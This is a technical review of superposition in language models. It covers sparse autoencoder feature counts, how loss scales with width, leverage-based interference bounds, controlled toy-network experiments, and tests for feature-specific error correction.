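Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in March 2024. The dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million features, and in all three an average of fewer than 300 were active on a token. Anthropic didn't publish the model's width, so outsiders can't calculate the feature load. They can do so for openly released autoencoders, including several that Borobia and colleagues measured:

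| Model | Width d | Dictionary size F | Feature load F/d | Active count k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 768 | 4,096 to 65,536 | 5.3 to 85.3 | 64, fixed in advance |
| SmolLM2-135M | 576 | 36,864 | 64 | fixed in advance |
| Two Qwen widths | 2,048 and 4,096 | 32,768 and 65,536 | 16 | fixed in advance |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | unpublished | 1, 4 and 34 million | unknown | below 300 on average |

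These active counts are far higher than in most of the toy experiments. The compressed computation networks that learned to share neurons had two active features on average, and the networks trained on pairwise ANDs usually had three. Interference differs less than the counts do, because the typical error of a linear readout is √(k/d) for k active features with random directions in d dimensions. This error is 0.20 for two active features in 50 neurons and 0.29 for 64 in Pythia's 768 dimensions.

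An error of 0.29 is still too large for the plain threshold readout. If every active feature had the value 1, this readout would wrongly count about 170 absent features as present per token with the smallest Pythia dictionary and 2,700 with the largest, when only 64 are present.

The estimates of k are uncertain mainly because whoever trains the autoencoder largely determines them. The Pythia autoencoders keep the 64 largest values on every token and set the rest to zero, so k is 64 however complicated the text is. Templeton and colleagues instead penalized the total size of the active values, and a stronger penalty would have left fewer values active. They chose the penalty's strength because it tended to produce interpretable features, and they had little confidence that it was the best choice.

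An average count of active features can also hide dense features, which are active on a large share of tokens and are often present in trained dictionaries. Since k is the sum of all the activation probabilities, 100 features that are each active on half of all tokens add 50 to it, as do a million features that are each active on one token in 20,000. The two cases cause different problems, because a readout's bias can remove the average effect of a dense feature but can't adjust for the particular tokens where a rare one is active.

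Autoencoders also leave part of the activation unexplained. The three for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, so as much as 35% could come from features that the count leaves out. If 300 features explain 65% and the missing features are equally strong, about 160 more are active on each token. If the missing features are half as strong, about 650 more are active, because each explains a quarter as much variance. Some of the remainder may instead be the autoencoder's error, or structure that isn't a sum of directions.

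The number of features, F, is even harder to estimate. Templeton and colleagues found that 2%, 35% and 65% of the features in their three dictionaries were dead, meaning never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live features. These figures don't set an upper limit on F, because the count was still rising at the largest dictionary size and rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries.

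Dictionaries can also overcount a model's features, since an autoencoder may split one feature into several, as Shi and colleagues note. They also cite Korznikov and colleagues on autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values. These score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, so a good score doesn't show that a dictionary lists the model's own features.

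The uncertainty about k matters more for predicting errors at run time, while the uncertainty about F matters more for reading the weights.

### How loss falls with width

A model's loss gives indirect evidence about feature load, because the effect of extra width on loss depends on whether the model leaves out rare features or represents them in superposition. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied this in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, with up to 10,240 features of unequal frequency, and used weight decay to control the amount of superposition. Ordinary weight decay shrinks the feature vectors, so the network drops rare features. A reversed version pushes every vector towards length 1, so the network represents all the features.

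In weak superposition, only the most frequent features have directions, and almost all of the loss comes from the ignored ones. Suppose the network represents the d most frequent features, and the frequency of the i-th feature falls as i^(−α), with α above 1. The total frequency of the ignored features, and therefore the loss, then falls as

1/d^(α − 1).

With α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%. The loss follows a power law only if the frequencies do.

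In strong superposition, every feature has a direction and the loss comes from overlaps between directions. The mean squared overlap is about 1/d, where d is the model's width, so doubling the width halves the loss. Liu and colleagues found this scaling for very different feature frequency distributions. The exponent was roughly the larger of 1 and 2(α − 1), where α measures how steeply frequencies fall, so it rose above 1 only for very steep distributions, with α above 1.5.

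To compare these predictions with language models, Liu and colleagues assumed that the features are the tokens in the model's vocabulary, so F is the vocabulary size. Each token's direction is its row in the output matrix, which turns the final activation into a score for every next token. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens in 2,000 dimensions has a feature load of 25.

They examined models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/d. They then fitted the loss with

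L = C/d^a + constant,

where the constant depends on the model family and dataset and covers the loss that extra width can't remove. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width removes about 47% of the part of the loss that depends on width. Token frequencies have an α close to 1, for which weak superposition predicts almost no improvement. The exponent they inferred for the Chinchilla models, from a well-known study of scaling, was similar at 0.88 ± 0.06.

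If tokens are the right features, this is good evidence that language models represent nearly all of them in overlapping directions. It is much weaker evidence about the middle layers, which also have to represent things like the language of a text or who owns which object. The fit also doesn't estimate k, the average number of active features. In the toy networks k was one, and when Liu and colleagues varied it, their frequency distribution limited it to about 7.5. Within that range the loss rose in proportion to k and the exponent stayed near 1.

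The exponent could also reflect depth, because wider models are usually deeper. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the fitted loss combines the effects of width and depth. Their explanation works only if the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate. The overlaps are weak evidence of efficient packing, since random directions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/d.

### The lowest possible interference

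To judge whether a dictionary's directions are well arranged, we need to know how much interference is unavoidable. Borobia and colleagues calculate this from the directions alone, without running the model on any text:

1. Give each feature a linear readout, scaled so that it returns 1 when only that feature is active with value 1.
2. Write every readout's response to every feature in an F × F table. The diagonal entries are all 1, and the other entries are interference.
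3. All the readouts use the same d dimensions, so the table has rank at most d. The squared entries of any such table with ones on its diagonal add up to at least F²/d.
4. Subtract F for the diagonal and divide by the number of other entries, F(F − 1).

The mean squared interference is therefore at least

(F − d) / (d(F − 1)).

This factor also appears in the noise formula of Guo and colleagues. It equals 1/3 for four features in two dimensions and about 0.0009 for 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions. Borobia and colleagues call it the rank-trace floor.

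How close a set of directions can come to this floor depends on each feature's leverage, which measures how much of the space the feature has to itself. With wᵢ as the direction of feature i, its leverage is

hᵢ = wᵢᵀ (w₁w₁ᵀ + … + w_F w_Fᵀ)⁻¹ wᵢ.

Leverages lie between 0 and 1 and always add up to d. A feature with a leverage of 1 has a dimension to itself, so a linear readout can isolate it completely. For any other feature, even the best linear readout picks up a total squared interference of 1/hᵢ − 1. Adding this up over all features and comparing it with the floor gives the ratio

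d / (F(F − d)) × (sum of 1/hᵢ − F).

The ratio is 1 if all leverages are equal and higher otherwise. The next table gives the ratio for four features in two dimensions, where the factor in front is 2/8 = 0.25. Every direction points along the horizontal or vertical axis.

| Arrangement | Leverages | Sum of 1/h | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two directions per axis, all of length 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 8 | 1 |
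| Two per axis, of lengths 2 and 1 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 | 12.5 | 2.125 |
| Three on one axis and one on the other, all of length 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 1 | 10 | 1.5 |

In the second arrangement, a readout scaled for the short direction picks up 2 from the long one on the same axis, or 4 when squared. A readout scaled for the long direction picks up 0.5 from the short one, or 0.25 when squared. Squared interference rises for the short directions by much more than it falls for the long ones, so the total is more than twice the minimum.

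The first arrangement reaches the floor exactly, although no readout could distinguish the two features that share an axis. Borobia and colleagues use a similar example to show that a ratio of 1 means only that the unavoidable interference is evenly spread, not that the arrangement is useful.

### Interference in released dictionaries

Borobia and colleagues applied the measure to 40 released matrices, 24 of them sparse autoencoder dictionaries and 16 from the feed-forward layers of a small language model, where each neuron counts as a feature. They scaled all directions to length 1, so differences in length couldn't affect the result. A high ratio then means some features are more crowded than others, as in the third arrangement above.

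All 40 matrices had ratios between 1.0055 and 1.2018. Random directions with matching F and d had ratios of at most 1.0005, so a ratio close to 1 is not evidence that training found an efficient arrangement. The excess above 1 is small on average. If the active features are a random set, a ratio of 1.2 adds as much interference as activating 20% more features.

A larger dictionary made almost no difference to the ratio. In Pythia-160m, the ratio was 1.067 at a feature load of 5.3, 1.075 at 42.7 and 1.073 at 85.3. Layer mattered more. In Qwen3-8B, the ratio was 1.20 at layer 17 and 1.02 at the last layer sampled, though other models showed different patterns across layers.

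Training an autoencoder might produce uneven leverage regardless of what the model learned. The research group EleutherAI had trained autoencoders on SmolLM2-135M and on a copy with random weights, using the same method and data at the same ten layers. The ratios were between 1.0038 and 1.0065 on the random copy, and at least 1.0105 at every layer of the trained model. This suggests that the excess comes from what the model learned, although Borobia and colleagues had only one such pair of models.

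A higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean more errors on real text. The measure treats all pairs of features as equally likely to be active together, but overlap between features that are never active together does no harm. It also counts dead features, which take up directions without affecting the autoencoder's output. Borobia and colleagues did not test whether a higher ratio makes an autoencoder's reconstructions worse or edits to a model less reliable.

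### How many active features a readout can tolerate

Leverage also limits how many features can be active before some readout must fail. Suppose features are either present or absent, and a readout may use any weighted sum followed by a threshold. Borobia and colleagues prove that no such readout can detect feature i correctly on every input with up to k active features if hᵢ is at most 1/2 and

(k − 1)² ≥ (F − 1) × hᵢ / (1 − hᵢ).

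The largest Pythia dictionary has an average leverage of 768/65,536, or 0.012. A feature with this leverage must fail on some input by the time the number of active features, k, reaches 29, and one with half this leverage by k = 21. If all features have equal leverage, failure is certain at about √d active features. This is in line with Garg and colleagues' result that the width needed for linear readouts grows quadratically with the number of active features.

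In the 40 released matrices, the first guaranteed failure came at between 13 and 45 active features, which was 4 to 40 fewer than for random directions with the same F and d.

The comparison is of limited use because the condition can prove failure but not success. In one small network, it proved failure only at 11 active features, although an exact calculation put the limit at about 4. Random directions may therefore also fail at loads where the condition does not prove failure. At k = 64, the setting of the Pythia autoencoders, failure on some inputs would be guaranteed even if all leverages were equal.

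These are all worst cases. They show that the readout fails for some set of active features, but not how often such sets occur in text.

### The same limit in 400 controlled networks

Released matrices can't show which training choices raise or lower the limit. Borobia and colleagues therefore trained 400 small networks, most with twice as many features as neurons. They calculated each feature's exact limit by solving an optimisation problem instead of using the bound above. A readout can detect the feature on every input if k is below this limit. The table shows the lowest limit of any feature.

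| Neurons d | Trained on squared error | Trained on the fourth power of the error | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 4.49 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 6.02 | 4.43 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 8.04 | 6.24 |
| 400 | 1.07 | 10.51 | 8.91 |

No network trained with squared error could guarantee detection of every feature when two or more were active at once, and the interference ratio was between 18.6 and 32.3. This fits the earlier finding that squared error makes networks ignore half the features, because an ignored feature has a very short direction and therefore very low leverage. The ratio stayed below 1.001 in networks trained with the fourth-power loss, which had earlier led networks to represent every feature with a code of shared neurons.

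Before training the networks with 400 neurons, Borobia and colleagues predicted a value of 10.79 for the fourth-power loss, based on the three smaller widths. They measured 10.510, an error of 2.6%. The close match shows that the limit grows steadily over this range, but it can't establish a law, because they fitted a curve with two free parameters to only three points.

The advantage of training also shrank with width. The limit of the trained networks was 42% higher than that of random directions at 50 neurons but only 18% higher at 400. All networks trained for 50,000 steps, so the largest ones may have needed more training. We can't assume that the advantage persists at the width of a language model.

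Doubling the number of features without adding neurons lowered the limit from 6.02 to 4.31 at 100 neurons and from 8.04 to 5.62 at 200. Doubling the activation probability during training, which doubled the average k, hardly changed the limit at 50 neurons and lowered it from 8.04 to 7.65 at 200. Training on inputs with more active features therefore didn't produce directions that tolerate more of them.

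All the leverage results come from one preprint by Borobia and colleagues. In its second version, they corrected three formal statements and withdrew two experimental conclusions from the first. They report that no measurement depended on the incorrect statements.

### Signs of error correction

Measurements of a dictionary's directions describe the interference within one layer. Much less of that interference may reach the output if later layers remove it, as the correction layers designed by Hänni and colleagues do. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, looked for signs of such correction in six language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters.

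A network that corrects errors should respond less to arbitrary changes in its activations than to changes along feature directions. To test this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activation at an early layer, turned it towards a chosen direction without changing its length, and measured how much the activation near the end of the model changed. Small turns had little effect. The researchers recorded how far the activation had to turn before the effect passed a threshold.

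The informative comparison is between single directions and mixtures of two. Suppose a push of size 1 is needed along either direction alone. If the model responds only to the overall size of a push, an even mixture also needs a size of 1. If each direction has its own independent threshold, the mixture needs a size of 1.41, because only 0.71 of each unit goes along either direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the points where the effect passed the threshold with

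x^q + y^q = 1,

where x and y are the pushes along the two directions, each measured relative to the push needed along that direction alone. An exponent q of 2 gives a circle, and larger values bulge towards a square.

When the exponent q is 2, a model with d dimensions can't be especially sensitive to more than d directions, so error correction for features in superposition requires q above 2. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B, with the extra push for an even mixture calculated from q.

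| Directions tested | Median exponent q | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between matched prompts, such as "he" and "she" versions | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| Most active sparse autoencoder features | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| Directions found by searching for large effects | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Differences between unmatched prompts | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Random directions | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Directions of greatest variation (PCA) | 1.97 | −0.5% |

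The differences between unmatched prompts are the best control, because they lack a shared concept but are otherwise like the differences between matched prompts. Exponents for the matched prompts also averaged above 2 in the other five models, and in tests with other layers, thresholds and sources of text.

The effect is small, but the tested directions may not match the model's features exactly. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested the effect of such a mismatch in a toy network with known features, trained to remove noise from inputs with two active features. The exponent was between 3 and 3.4 along the true directions, and between 2.3 and 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones. The exponents in language models could therefore come from stronger error correction that the test only partly detects.

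These results are better evidence for error correction than the earlier experiments on GPT-2 small, because they show that sensitivity depends on the kind of direction. They don't show that language models remove interference between layers, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim added the disturbances themselves and did not measure the interference that a model's own features cause. They note that the models may have learned a general robustness to small changes, or may pull unusual activations back towards typical ones without treating features separately. In preliminary experiments, a search for directions with high exponents also found some that didn't behave like features.

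The test also provides little evidence about high loads, because the main experiments used prompts of only five tokens and none of the variations deliberately raised the number of active features. Correction layers are expected to fail abruptly at high load. Researchers could look for this failure by adding items to the prompt, measuring how strongly absent features register at successive layers, and checking whether those false readings stop shrinking from layer to layer.
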